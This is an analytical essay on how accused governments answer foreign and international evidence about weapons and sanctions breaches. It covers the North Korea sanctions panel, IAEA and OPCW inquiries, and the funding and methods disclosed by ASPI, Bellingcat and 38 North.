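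North Korea put a spy satellite into orbit in November 2023, after two failed attempts. It soon claimed to have photographed the White House, the Pentagon and American aircraft carriers, but it released none of the pictures, and officials and experts again doubted the satellite's abilities, according to The Korea Times' *US, S. Korea cast doubt over NK's satellite photos* (2023). This time the experts had no pictures to examine. Pyongyang may have withheld them to hide how bad or how good they were.

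### When the two governments speak up

Kim Yo Jong was answering people who thought North Korea was weaker than it claimed, while Iranian officials answer people who think Iran is hiding something dangerous. As with China's silos, deterrence gives Pyongyang a reason to argue with experts who call its missiles unproven and to ignore those who find more missiles. Kim Jong Un had called for the mass production of warheads and missiles in his 2018 New Year's address, so pictures of missile bases were consistent with what he had said.

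North Korea most likely attacked CSIS because it was then negotiating with the United States, and the CSIS report helped Americans who thought the talks were pointless. Iran was in the same position in the spring of 2025. There are too few cases to be confident, but the state of the talks explains the replies better than the analysts' nationality does. 38 North's analysts were just as close to Washington as CSIS's, and North Korea seems not to have attacked them.

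## Does the objection disappear when an international body uses the evidence?

Russia rejected the MH17 findings even when a UN agency adopted them, but Russia had no part in the investigation behind them. A fairer test is an international body that the accused state belongs to and whose staff check outside evidence before using it. The IAEA, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the UN's panel of experts on North Korea have all worked this way.

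### A UN panel with Russian and Chinese members

The Security Council set up a panel in 2009 to report on breaches of its sanctions against North Korea. According to Davenport (2024) in *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, the secretary-general appointed the eight members, who included a Russian and a Chinese national. North Korea did not let them in, so they relied on information from governments, shipping records, commercial satellite images and research by think tanks.

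One of the panel's last cases shows how a UN body can check private research. In January 2024 a missile hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv. Conflict Armament Research, a British group that examines weapons found on battlefields, concluded that it was North Korean, partly from the pattern of bolts around the igniter and Korean characters on some components. Three panel members went to Ukraine in April and, Reuters reported, reached the same conclusion. *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) includes both inquiries. It is the first report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of governments that took over the panel's work.

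By then Russia had ended the panel by vetoing the renewal of its mandate on 28 March 2024. China abstained and the other 13 Council members voted in favour. The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, called the panel "a weapon" and accused it of printing biased information, analysing newspaper headlines and assessing poor-quality photographs, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. The complaint about photographs could be fair in some cases, since a blurry picture of a ship does not show what is in its containers. But the UN's summary of the meeting does not record him naming any finding that the panel got wrong.

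Russia's other actions suggest that the panel's sources were not the main problem. UN News' *General Assembly debates Russia’s veto of DPR Korea sanctions panel* reports that Nebenzia offered to extend the panel for a year if the Council agreed to update the sanctions. Russia would be unlikely to offer this if it thought the panel hopelessly biased. The panel had also begun to investigate Russia's purchases of North Korean weapons. In August 2023 Russia had ended a UN panel on Mali whose experts accused Wagner, a Russian mercenary group, of widespread abuses (Eagle News' *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN’s N.Korea sanctions*). But Russia abstained on the UN's Sudan panel and let it continue, although Nebenzia criticised the quality of its recent work (*Explanation of vote by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia*).

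China's representatives said little about the panel's evidence in these debates. They argued that the sanctions were too harsh and should not last indefinitely. *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China joined Russia in vetoing the renewal of another panel, on Iran. But both governments had rejected the return of UN sanctions on Iran a year earlier, so they had a reason to oppose that panel whatever evidence it used.

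### The group that replaced the panel

Eleven countries formed the MSMT in October 2024: the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and five European states. Its membership made it much easier for North Korea and Russia to call the monitors Western. The group has no Russian or Chinese experts who might object to weak claims or obstruct strong ones.

Many of its claims are also hard to check. The first report credits most of its figures and satellite pictures to "an MSMT participating state" without saying which. One such state estimated that Russian ships had carried as many as 9 million rounds of ammunition from North Korea in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a British non-profit, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million for a longer period, August 2023 to March 2025. The two estimates may not cover the same types of ammunition, and a government may have better information, but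 outsiders can examine the sources only for the lower estimate.

North Korea called the MSMT "a political tool" in June 2025 but defended its own military cooperation with Russia as a legitimate exercise of sovereign rights (StratNews Global's *North Korea Defends Russia Ties As Legal, Criticises UN Report*). In April, it had publicly acknowledged sending troops to Russia. So it was disputing the group's right to judge the cooperation much more than the cooperation's existence.

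In January 2026 North Korea's UN mission complained that the MSMT had been "recklessly formed" outside the UN system, according to a Reuters report in the Daily Maverick. Hou (2026) writes in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* that Pyongyang called it a "ghost group" that September, after a report on North Korean workers abroad. The lack of a UN mandate is a real weakness, but North Korea showed no more respect for the mandate when there was one. In April 2024 its ambassador warned against leaving the Security Council as "a tool of the United States".

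Other governments seem to care more about the mandate. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that some Council members appear to feel the MSMT has less authority than a body the Council has approved. It suggests that the MSMT add members and explain more of how it works.

*The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) reports that the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) notified 35 countries named in the report before publishing it, and included replies that offered new information or described action they had taken. This gives those countries a reason to respond to the substance of the findings before a public argument begins.

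The panel's closure has also brought private analysts closer to the Council. James Byrne, the head of the Open Source Centre, briefed the Council in person on 30 April 2026. Bahrain was among the members that had asked for the meeting, so the interest was not purely Western. Six months later, 11 countries and the European Union highlighted the MSMT's findings and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). But most of the governments acting on the findings had also produced them.

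### Whose information may nuclear inspectors use?

The IAEA uses inspections and other measures, called safeguards, to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. How often inspectors visited used to depend largely on the type of facility. The agency then developed a "state-level concept", under which it plans inspections for a country as a whole. Its staff consider all the relevant information they have, including satellite images, other open sources and what one state or organisation tells the agency about another state ("third-party information").

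Russia began to object strongly at an IAEA board meeting in June 2012. For *Russia's Safeguards Problem* (2012), Hibbs had about three dozen conversations but still could not establish exactly what Moscow opposed. Most people he asked thought the problem was Russia's relationship with the West. In November 2011 the IAEA had reported on Iran's suspected weapons work, and Russia worried that findings based on intelligence could help justify an American attack. Russia also complained that the IAEA had let South Korea off lightly for enriching uranium without reporting it, and some Western experts agreed in principle.

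Russia was also concerned about the agency's staff. Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, reports that Russian diplomats knew that senior officials who had guided the reform came from laboratories and agencies tied to the US government. Moscow thus viewed an international body with the same suspicion that rival states have of think tanks.

The clearest version of Russia's position is an October 2014 speech by its representative to the IAEA, Grigory Berdennikov, reproduced in Arms Control Law's *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (2014). Berdennikov accepted that the agency could use all relevant information, including open sources and material from organisations and private individuals. But he wanted it to disclose the source of any information its own inspectors had not gathered, and to defend that information openly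 before the board. Third parties would have to submit their information "in an official and open manner". Otherwise, he said, intelligence services might turn the safeguards department "into their branch".

These are reasonable demands, and open-source analysts could meet most of them more easily than intelligence agencies could. An analyst can publish an image with its date and coordinates, while an agency may be unable to say how it got a document. The demand for official submission is more awkward, because a think tank's report will look more aligned with a government if that government has to submit it.

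Russia had also supplied third-party information. Hibbs recalls that Russia told the agency about South Africa's nuclear weapons work in the early 1990s. In 2002 Russia gave the agency information that supported its doubts about American claims that Iraq had restarted its weapons programme. The Iraqi case is a good argument for letting rival states contribute evidence, because Russia had a reason to look for weaknesses in the American claims.

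Russia's objections had some effect. In August 2014, after seven rounds of consultations, the agency's director general promised in a report of more than 60 pages that political considerations would not influence inspection plans. Berdennikov called the report "a significant step", and in September the member states adopted a resolution on safeguards by consensus. So for a time Russia was willing to discuss the conditions on which the agency could use outside evidence.

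In a later statement published by Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's weapons programmes, Russia complained that the agency still lacked clear rules for handling information from other countries. In 2025 Russia went further, saying when discussing Iran that third-party information was "not a reliable source and basis for conclusions" (Iran Watch). Berdennikov's objection had been much narrower, asking only for safeguards on how the agency used such information.

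### Iran's answer to the agency

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA reported on four places in Iran where it suspected undeclared nuclear work, most of it more than 20 years old. Iran replied three days later with a long note, which the agency circulated to members as INFCIRC/1297. Iran (2025) objected to "unverified information derived from open sources" and to intelligence from known third parties, by which it meant mainly Israel. It accused Israel of sabotaging its nuclear sites and assassinating its scientists.

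Iran had good reason to discount what Israel said. But it also claimed that the agency's main assessments were "entirely derived" from Israeli material, which is hard to believe given its own note. Iran spent much of that note trying to explain uranium particles that inspectors had found in samples they took themselves. Even if Israel told inspectors where to look, it could not control what they found unless someone had planted the particles. Iran did suggest this, saying that its security services had found clues pointing to sabotage, and promised to provide more documents later.

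Iran also disputed the evidence site by site. The agency believed that Iran had run a small undeclared plant at Varamin between 1999 and 2003 and had later moved containers from there to a site called Turquzabad. Iran said Varamin had produced sodium sulphate, an ordinary industrial chemical, until 2004, when it closed for economic reasons. The agency had found no trace of sodium sulphate, but Iran argued that this did not prove the chemical had never been there.

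On the containers, Iran objected that the agency was relying on "a single poor-quality satellite image". This is a fair point about what one image can prove, because containers look alike. Iran also denied that anyone had removed containers intact from Turquzabad, and said it had shown the agency a film of workers taking one apart to prove how quickly they could do it.

All this was far more than Araghchi had offered in April about the wall near Natanz, probably because the agency could report unsatisfactory answers to a board that could vote against Iran. But Iran was still refusing to explain the tunnels near Natanz.

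Iran also cited the agency when the agency's findings helped Iran's case. It quoted the finding that there were "no credible indications" of a current, undeclared "structured nuclear program", meaning a nuclear weapons programme. It added that 493 of the 682 inspections in a group of 32 countries had taken place in Iran.

The nationality of inspectors still mattered inside the agency. Iran had withdrawn its approval of several inspectors after Britain, France and Germany backed a resolution against it, and wrote that it could not be expected to trust inspectors from "such states". But it did not reject the whole staff, and pointed out that the agency had 125 inspectors from various countries in its Iran office. This mix let Iran exclude inspectors it distrusted while continuing to admit others.

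After the bombing of its nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026, Iran complained more about the IAEA's impartiality than about its sources. In June 2026 the agency said its lack of access to the sites was a proliferation concern. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi did not deny that inspectors lacked access, but he blamed the attackers and told the agency not to make a technical report "a tool of political pressure", according to Iran Daily's *Tehran rejects use of IAEA report as ‘tool of political pressure’*. The agency had not condemned the strikes, so better evidence about the sites would not have answered his complaint.

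### Syria, Russia and the White Helmets

In 2018 the OPCW's members voted, over Russia's opposition, to create a team that would identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In its first report, in April 2020, the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks around Ltamenah in March 2017. Russia, Syria's main military ally, replied with an eight-page paper.

The Russian Federation's *On the OPCW Investigations into Incidents of the Alleged Use* (2020) names nine organisations as sources that served the Syrian opposition and took money from hostile states. They include the Syrian Archive, which preserves videos of the war, Human Rights Watch, which accepts no government money, and Syria Civil Defence (the White Helmets), a rescue service in opposition areas that did receive Western government funding. Russia added that the OPCW report cited unnamed specialists and institutes more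 than 50 times without giving their national affiliations.

Russia's stronger objection concerned the chain of custody, meaning the record of who held a sample between its collection and the laboratory. Russia raised it in a second paper, *Analysis of the Report by the Investigation and Identification Team* (2021), which examined an attack on the town of Saraqib. The White Helmets collected samples there on 5 February 2018 and gave them to the OPCW two weeks later. This gap is a real weakness because someone could have tampered with the samples, but it does not prove Russia's further claim that falsification by the White Helmets was "the only explanation" for the laboratory results.

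Moscow also complained that investigators had never visited the sites. The complaint was fair in the case of the Shayrat airbase, because Syria had invited OPCW inspectors there in 2017 and Russia and Iran had formally proposed an inspection. But the attribution team did not get full access to Syria for any investigation until President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. When an accused state keeps investigators out, they have to rely on evidence from others, and the state's ally can then object to whoever supplied it.

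Russia did not object to all private or open-source evidence. In its 2020 paper, it criticises the team for ignoring internet videos of rebels digging up old Syrian bombs. A document that the United Nations (2020) circulated describes interviews by a Russian foundation about another alleged attack, in Douma. The foundation's head said that 15 witnesses from a hospital, 10 residents of the building and 300 people living nearby provided "undisputable proof" that nobody had used chemical weapons. The Syrian government controlled Douma by then, so the witnesses' reason to fear contradicting it was at least as strong as the White Helmets' reason to accuse it.

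Assad's government also mixed accusations with technical argument. Syria (2023) called the OPCW's Douma report a falsification but attached preliminary observations and promised a scientific study. OPCW (2026) reports that the team in a later investigation, into an attack on Kafr Zeita, considered the government's position and found no "concrete information" to support it.

The Kafr Zeita team had staff from all five of the OPCW's regional groups and consulted outside experts of different nationalities who had not worked on the case before. It also used the chemistry of the gas cylinder's paint, corrosion and brass valve to test whether someone had staged the attack. It concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder, which released chlorine and injured 35 people it could name.

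Syria's new authorities helped with this investigation by letting the team into the country and handing over documents. The team says it used the same methods as before, so Syria's attitude changed because it had a new government. The new leaders had fought Assad and lost nothing by accepting evidence against his air force. Russia did not change its position. Its mission to the UN said that the team remained illegitimate and that the political environment had "nothing to do with it". The mission also cited former OPCW inspectors who said that the organisation had heavily edited its Douma report. The OPCW's leadership rejects the inspectors' criticism, but that criticism deserves more attention than a list of the White Helmets' donors because the inspectors had worked for the OPCW.

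### What the official stamp changed

International backing made the biggest difference to third states, because it gave them something to vote on. In April 2021, after the Ltamenah report, the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. On 12 June 2025, nine days after Iran's note, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Alliances surely influenced both votes, and the abstentions show that many governments were unconvinced or unwilling to choose. The bodies also had laboratory results and inspection records that think tanks could not have produced, so official status alone does not explain why their findings were persuasive.

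An accused state's duty to answer depended on which agreements it had signed. Iran replied to the IAEA in detail because of its safeguards agreement, and Syria and Russia, both members of the OPCW, submitted technical papers to it. North Korea had no comparable relationship with the UN panel and did not open its sites, despite the panel's official status.

None of these bodies got an accused government to accept an unwelcome conclusion. Including the accused state or its ally also carried a risk, since Russia could close the North Korea panel with a single vote. It could not shut down the IAEA or the OPCW this way, because their members can decide by majority and no country has a veto. Both therefore kept working while Russia objected to their sources.

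## Has disclosing funding, staff and methods changed the response?

Think tanks can't give themselves a UN mandate, but they can disclose who funds them, where their staff used to work, and what data and methods they used. A list of funders helps a reader guess which subjects an organisation will choose and whom it may be reluctant to offend, while a published method lets a reader check a finding without trusting the organisation.

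### ASPI's money

ASPI, the Canberra think tank that mapped suspected detention sites in Xinjiang, told an Australian Senate committee in an opening statement that it takes "great pride" in its transparency. It has good grounds for this, since it names its sponsors and publishes the purpose and amount of each payment, often to the cent. The figures below are in millions of Australian dollars and come from ASPI (2021), ASPI (2025) and ASPI's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025).

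| | 2019–20 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 11.4 | 12.2 | 14.3 |
| From Australian governments | 7.8 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| From the US government | 1.37 | 1.41 | 0.79 |
| US share of the total | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| From arms companies | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

ASPI's totals for the two years are not quite comparable, because the 2024–25 total includes A$2.5 million from the Australian Defence Department for an office in Washington and the 2023–24 total leaves out the same sum. ASPI's income therefore did not really grow. A cancelled project would also lower the American figure for 2023–24 by about A$152,000.

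Australian governments provide about two-thirds of ASPI's income and the federal government owns it outright, so these accounts don't support the idea that it is mainly an American operation. But the column giving each payment's purpose is much more useful to a critic than the totals. In 2019–20 the US State Department paid A$762,560, through an intermediary, for research that included a map of China's technology companies. The US embassy in Canberra paid A$400,577 for work that included a tracker of Chinese universities' military links. The British embassy in China gave A$18,334 towards "Uyghurs for sale", a report on Uyghur labour. These payments show that governments in dispute with China were paying for research about China, though not that ASPI got anything wrong.

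Chinese state media were using ASPI's funding against it by 2020. CGTN's *ASPI paid for 'intellectual credibility' in anti-China policies* said that "money, not facts" lay behind ASPI's conclusions. The only figure it gave was nearly A$450,000 from the State Department to track Chinese research links with Australian universities, which came from an Australian newspaper rather than ASPI's accounts. CGTN said the exact number was hard to verify, but ASPI's accounts show an embassy payment close to that amount.

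CGTN also chose carefully which of ASPI's funders to name. It named NATO, which gave ASPI A$5,799 in 2019–20, and the arms makers Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, which together gave about A$44,000, or 0.4% of ASPI's funding. It did not mention the Australian Defence Department, which gave A$4 million. Anyone who reads ASPI's accounts can see how misleading this selection is, but few of CGTN's readers were likely to check them.

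In November 2023, a mistaken funding statement quickly drew a response. ASPI published a report on foreign influencers who help spread Chinese propaganda, and its website said the State Department had paid for most of the work. The next day Andy Boreham, a New Zealander living in Shanghai, called this "ironic" on X. ASPI then said it had uploaded text from an older report by mistake and that nobody had sponsored the new one. The State Department also said it had not paid.

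Radio Free Asia, which is itself funded by the US government, rated the claim "misleading" in *Did the US fund an Aussie report on pro-China social media influencers?* That seems a little harsh on Boreham, who had repeated what ASPI's own page said. The fact-check also reports that the State Department provided 11.9% of ASPI's income in 2021–22.

### When the American money stopped

In early 2025 the US government froze much of its foreign aid, including grants to ASPI. If American money had been Beijing's real objection, losing it should have softened Beijing's criticism of ASPI at least a little.

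On 11 March China's Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded to reports that someone at ASPI had complained on social media about the freeze. Zhao (2025), in *Australian anti-China think tank decried*, attributes the post to an ASPI analyst, while Xinhua's *China hopes int'l community will join voices denouncing, resisting disinformation campaigns* (2025) attributes it to ASPI's head. Neither quotes the post. Both say the writer complained of lacking "anti-China" materials, a term a think tank is unlikely to use for its own work. Mao said that the post exposed ASPI's "hypocritical" nature and that there was "no credibility to speak of". She listed American agencies and arms dealers among its funders and said that its findings had often turned out to be false, but neither account of her remarks gives an example of a false finding.

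Beijing treated the loss of American money as further proof that ASPI had depended on it. This interpretation was convenient for Beijing but not unreasonable. Zhao cites a Wall Street Journal report that US grants made up 10 to 12% of ASPI's funding but paid for about 70% of its China research since 2019. If that is right, the percentages in ASPI's annual reports greatly understate how much its work on China relied on Washington. Readers judging a report on Xinjiang need to know who paid for that research, and the institute's total income is not much help.

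Some of ASPI's Australian critics make a better case than Beijing does. Laurenceson (2024), in *Mega-thinktanks have one dangerous thing in common*, counts A$35.5 million in base funding from the Defence Department since 2018. He asks why an institute with so much money employs nobody who seriously questions Australia's ever closer military ties with the United States. He adds that the previous government stopped funding China Matters, a much smaller China policy organisation. ASPI's director has said the quality of China Matters' research varied. Laurenceson runs a competing institute, so he has an interest in how the government shares out this money. But he also writes that he doesn't want ASPI to close, and that hardly anyone in Australia does.

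He objects to what analysts study and to the views of the people they hire, and publishing accounts does not fix either. ASPI can disclose all its funding and still employ no one who would look for evidence supporting the other side.

Laurenceson's own institute has faced similar distrust, but over Chinese funding. Huang Xiangmo, a Chinese businessman, provided a third of its initial funding. That money ended in 2016, and by 2022 the institute's university was paying 95% of its costs, but critics have still called it a tool of Beijing.

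### Bellingcat's donors

Bellingcat's early funders included the Open Society Foundations and the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), according to Bellingcat (2020). NED is a private American organisation that gets nearly all its money from Congress. Russia banned it as "undesirable" in 2015.

Bellingcat's *Annual Accounts 2020* (2021) lists €112,524 from NED out of a total income of €1.72 million. Adam Smith International, Zinc Network and Chemonics, three contractors that do a lot of work for the British or American governments, paid about €125,000 more. The accounts do not show where the contractors' money originally came from. If it all came from governments, about 14% of Bellingcat's income that year had some link to Western states. The largest source of income was its training workshops, which brought in €587,080. The only payment that Bellingcat classed as government income was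 €3,876 from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, of which Russia is a member.

Bellingcat said at the time that it took no money directly from governments. That was true, but the statement did not cover government money received through intermediaries. Its rules have since become stricter. Bellingcat's *Fundraising Policy* (2022) still allowed government money that came through an independent private foundation. Bellingcat (2025) rules out money from institutions that act as "intermediate distributors of government funds", though it allows grants from the European Commission and the UN. It also says no single funder should provide more than 15% of the annual budget.

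But as Bellingcat tightened its rules on government money, it became less open about its other donors. Russia labelled it a "foreign agent" in 2021, and Bellingcat's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) says that it continued to disclose all its funding "to the full". The 2022 ban then exposed its supporters to more risk. The 2025 policy lets institutions ask Bellingcat not to name them, and gives the ban as an example of a reason to ask. Bellingcat and its auditors always know who these donors are, and such donations should not exceed half of the budget.

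Bellingcat's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) names eight funders and says that many others prefer not to be named. Its *Consolidated Annual Accounts 2024* (2025) attributes that year's rise in income, from €4.5 million to €10.7 million, mainly to unexpected donations to its American arm. A Russian official can fairly ask where the money came from, though Moscow's own ban is part of the reason Bellingcat may not say.

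There is no sign that any of this softened Moscow's response. Russia imposed both labels after Bellingcat published its detailed accounts for 2020. The accounts probably had little influence on either decision, since Bellingcat had recently identified the Russian security officers who poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

### The government that paid for 38 North

In 2018 the website 38 North belonged to the US-Korea Institute at Johns Hopkins University. *Disputed US think tank to close in May* (Kim, 2018) reports that South Korea, a US ally, gave the institute US$1.87 million a year, about 60% of its budget. The institute relied on this money so heavily that when Seoul decided to stop paying that spring, it announced that it would close.

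Each side blamed the other. Sources in South Korea's National Assembly said the institute had ignored a request from both main parties for proper spending records (Choi, *'USKI presented no proper records'*, 2018). The institute's chairman, the former American diplomat Robert Gallucci, said it had refused to change its leadership, and he complained of "utterly inappropriate meddling" (Associated Press, *US think tank on Korea to close as SKorea cuts funds*, 2018). The institute's director told The Korea Times that Seoul had every right to stop the money, but that no think tank in Washington would accept its demands over staff and rules.

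Both sides could be right. A funder is entitled to ask for records, and it can also use the request to pressure a director it dislikes.

38 North survived, as its founder had promised in *38 North Will Continue* (Wit 2018). That November it published the article attacking the New York Times over North Korea's missile bases, which took a position close to Seoul's. So the site did not turn against its former funder, though one article by one analyst can't show much about its independence. North Korea seems never to have made an issue of the money, even though its rival, South Korea, had provided more than half of the institute's funding.

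### Former officials and borrowed staff

ASPI publishes a good deal about its staff. In 2024–25 it had eight visiting fellows, all on loan from governments or armed forces. Australia's signals intelligence agency, air force and Defence Department each sent one. The others came from the US Army War College, Japan's police and defence ministry, South Korea's arms procurement agency and the French armed forces ministry. The fellow from the Australian Defence Department, Joe Keary, produced ASPI's website about Chinese coercion at sea and in the air.

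A serving defence official wrote research on China that ASPI published as the work of an independent institute. A Chinese official could criticise this more effectively than a A$5,799 grant from NATO. But the quoted Chinese attacks of 2020 and 2025 were about money and did not mention the seconded staff. That may be because it is easier to explain to the public who paid for a report than what a secondment is.

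Government careers are common in this field. Burton (2018) writes in *Korea's terrible DC blunder* that most of Washington's Korea analysts have worked in national security, including at the Defense Department and the CIA. People with this background often know more about missiles than anyone else who is free to publish. An organisation that refused to hire them would look more independent but might make more mistakes.

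Rival states have objected to staff whether or not they were named. Russia held the American careers of senior IAEA officials against them, but it also complained when the OPCW left out its specialists' national affiliations. Publishing biographies would have answered the complaint about the OPCW, but it would probably have led to more objections like the one to the IAEA officials.

Naming staff can also put them in danger, as the Moscow court's order to arrest Christo Grozev shows. Bellingcat names its directors and board members but thanks some contributors only by nickname. Its report for 2021 does disclose an awkward award, a Czech medal given to Grozev for the "security of the state".

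### Did published methods draw an answer?

Bellingcat promises to publish its methods with every finding and never to use anonymous sources. These promises put Eliot Higgins in a strong position when he challenged Moscow to identify one fake. In the letters that followed, he told the Foreign Ministry that, according to journalists, the Defence Ministry would not respond to Bellingcat's criticism of the Defence Ministry's claims about MH17.

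But the Foreign Ministry did send its technical letter after repeated public requests, so published data has drawn a technical answer at least once. Xinjiang officials also disputed ASPI's list of sites after ASPI published the coordinates.

The CGTN article about ASPI's funding quoted the Australian Citizens Party, a minor party that had looked up one of the references in ASPI's work on Uyghur labour. The party said the source described subsidies meant mostly to cover recruitment companies' costs and did not support ASPI's claim. Right or wrong, the party could make this objection only because ASPI had cited its source.

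Openness did not necessarily cause these replies. The analysts who found China's missile silos also published their images and reasoning, and Beijing hardly responded. Publishing a method lets the accused government give a technical answer, but it may still choose not to.

Openness about methods also helps less when the data is not open. In 2019 a gunman killed a Chechen exile in a Berlin park, and Bellingcat identified the suspect as Vadim Krasikov, a Russian. It relied largely on telephone records, but also compared photographs. Ordinary readers can follow the argument, but they can't lawfully obtain someone's telephone records to repeat the work.

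In May 2021, Bellingcat used search engines, social media and soldiers' study flashcards to show exactly which shelters held American nuclear weapons in Europe. The Pentagon said it was investigating. Although the finding went against Western interests and the method was fully public, so anyone could have repeated it, Russia declared Bellingcat a foreign agent the same year.

### What experiments on disclosure found

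Experiments on conflicts of interest give some reason to expect little from funding disclosure. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes the best known, in which students guessed the value of coins in jars. They saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned money for accuracy. Advisers, who could examine the jars closely, sent them a suggested figure.

Advisers who earned more when the guesser was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if guessers did not know about this incentive and about $24 if they did, so disclosure made the advice more biased.

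The guessers did discount the advice once they knew about the conflict, but not enough to correct for it. Their average guesses were about $14 with honest advice, $17 with an undisclosed conflict and $18 with a disclosed one. They also earned less with disclosure than without it. The researchers suggested that some advisers may have felt exaggerating was fairer once they had warned the listener, and that some may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. The second reason is the problem Crawford and Sobel described.

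Unlike these advisers, think tanks put their names on their work, other people can check it, and they can turn a funder down. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to avoid it if they had to disclose it. Bellingcat's stricter rules on government money fit this result, though Bellingcat may have had other reasons for adopting them.

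Expert readers react strongly to funding labels too. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, a government health agency or no funder. The 269 doctors who replied could tell more rigorous trials from less rigorous ones, but their odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the government agency had. This was true even for the most rigorous trials.

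The doctors had some reason to be suspicious, since companies have an interest in favorable results. But they discounted rigorous research as heavily as weak research, and ASPI and Bellingcat accuse their critics of doing the same.

*Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein, 2017) tested affiliation instead of funding. Doberstein gave Canadian government analysts policy studies and randomly varied the stated authors. The analysts rated the same text as much more credible when it was attributed to academics than when it was attributed to a think tank or an advocacy group. None of the participants in these experiments was judging an accusation against their own country, so a foreign ministry might discount such sources even more heavily.

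### Courts, journalists and third states

Disclosure of methods has mattered most in court. In the MH17 trial, the Dutch judges rejected the Russian missile maker's calculations because other experts could not check them. In Berlin, prosecutors used Bellingcat's research to show that Krasikov had a false identity and links to Russian intelligence. Grozev testified, which let the defence question him about how he knew. In December 2021 the court sentenced Krasikov to life in prison and found that he had killed on behalf of the Russian state.

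Funding disclosure helps journalists more than it helps rival governments, because journalists can use it to correct errors. Radio Free Asia could check the 2023 claim about ASPI partly because ASPI normally states who paid for each report. News organisations have also learned Bellingcat's methods and now use them on their own stories, so fewer findings depend on trusting Bellingcat.

Third states sometimes act on open-source findings when they have little reason to protect the accused. In February 2024 a vessel spilled oil off Tobago. Bellingcat and its volunteers identified the vessel, used satellite images to trace its route from Panama, and later found the tug that had been towing it, which had gone to Angola. Bellingcat says this led Trinidad and Tobago to work with Angola to arrest the tug. This is the third level of acceptance, acting on the findings, but the accused was a ship's owner,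 not a government. Responding in 2021 to evidence of a massacre by men in Ethiopian army uniforms, Ethiopia's embassy in London called the footage "distressing" and suggested there would be an investigation. Neither case shows whether Bellingcat's openness persuaded anyone, since both governments could have been reacting to the publicity.

Better evidence would come from collecting official replies over many years and recording whether each contained a factual objection that others could check. If such objections became more common after an organisation began publishing its coordinates, but not for similar organisations that kept theirs private, disclosure would probably explain some of the change. The organisations compared would have to research the same subject, because Beijing answers differently about camps than about silos. The comparison would also have to establish whether disclosure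 came before or after government attacks, since organisations often publish more about themselves after being attacked.

To test whether disclosure affects how third states respond, researchers could give diplomats from those states the same satellite report with different funding statements, and let only some of them see the underlying data. The most convincing sign that disclosure had changed a rival state's response would be replication by a Chinese or Russian institute that downloaded the coordinates, checked every site and published the results, including those its own government disliked.

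## When has evidence from the other side been accepted, and did joint work help?

China once came close to replicating an unwelcome foreign measurement nationwide, though it was of air pollution, not weapons. In 2008 the US Embassy in Beijing began measuring PM2.5, particles no more than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across, with a rooftop monitor, and it posted the readings on Twitter every hour. Although the embassy represented a rival government, China was publishing its own PM2.5 readings within five years.

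### The monitor on the embassy roof

For several years, the US embassy published the only daily PM2.5 data publicly available for Beijing. *Association Between PM2.5 and Daily Hospital Admissions for Heart Failure*, a medical study of the city, used the embassy's readings because China's monitoring network did not begin reporting until 2013.

China's older pollution index covered larger particles and two gases. Cities had a reason to understate it, because a day that scored under 100 counted as a "blue sky day" and a city needed 85% of its days to qualify for full credit. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, describe three earlier studies that found suspicious patterns around 100. The largest covered 86 cities and found a sharp jump at 100 in about half of them. The jump was bigger on days with good visibility, when residents would have had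 the most trouble noticing pollution.

In mid-May 2012 the American consulate in Shanghai started monitoring air quality too. On 5 June Wu Xiaoqing, a vice minister of environmental protection, told foreign embassies to stop. He said only the Chinese government could monitor and publish air quality, and that data from others might not be rigorous (Olesen, 2012). He argued that the readings went against the spirit of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, according to Eco-Business' *China says only it has right to monitor air pollution*. CECC, a US congressional commission on China, quotes him calling the readings "unrepresentative".

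Wu mostly disputed the embassy's right to publish, but he was right that one monitor on one roof can't represent air quality across a city the size of Beijing. The embassy acknowledged on its website that its equipment had limits. The US government still refused to stop publishing the readings. A State Department spokesman said Chinese embassies were free to measure the air in Washington, according to AFP's *US won't stop tweeting China air quality readings* (2012).

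From 2012 the central government rebuilt its own air monitoring network. Turiel and Kaufmann write that it increased the number of monitored cities from 86 to 363, added PM2.5 and stopped counting blue sky days. After a transition period, stations sent hourly readings straight to the ministry, so city officials no longer handled them. Beijing alone has had 35 stations since 2013, according to *Air pollution and hospitalization of patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis in Beijing*. The larger network addressed the problem of relying on a single monitor much better than stopping the embassy from publishing its readings would have.

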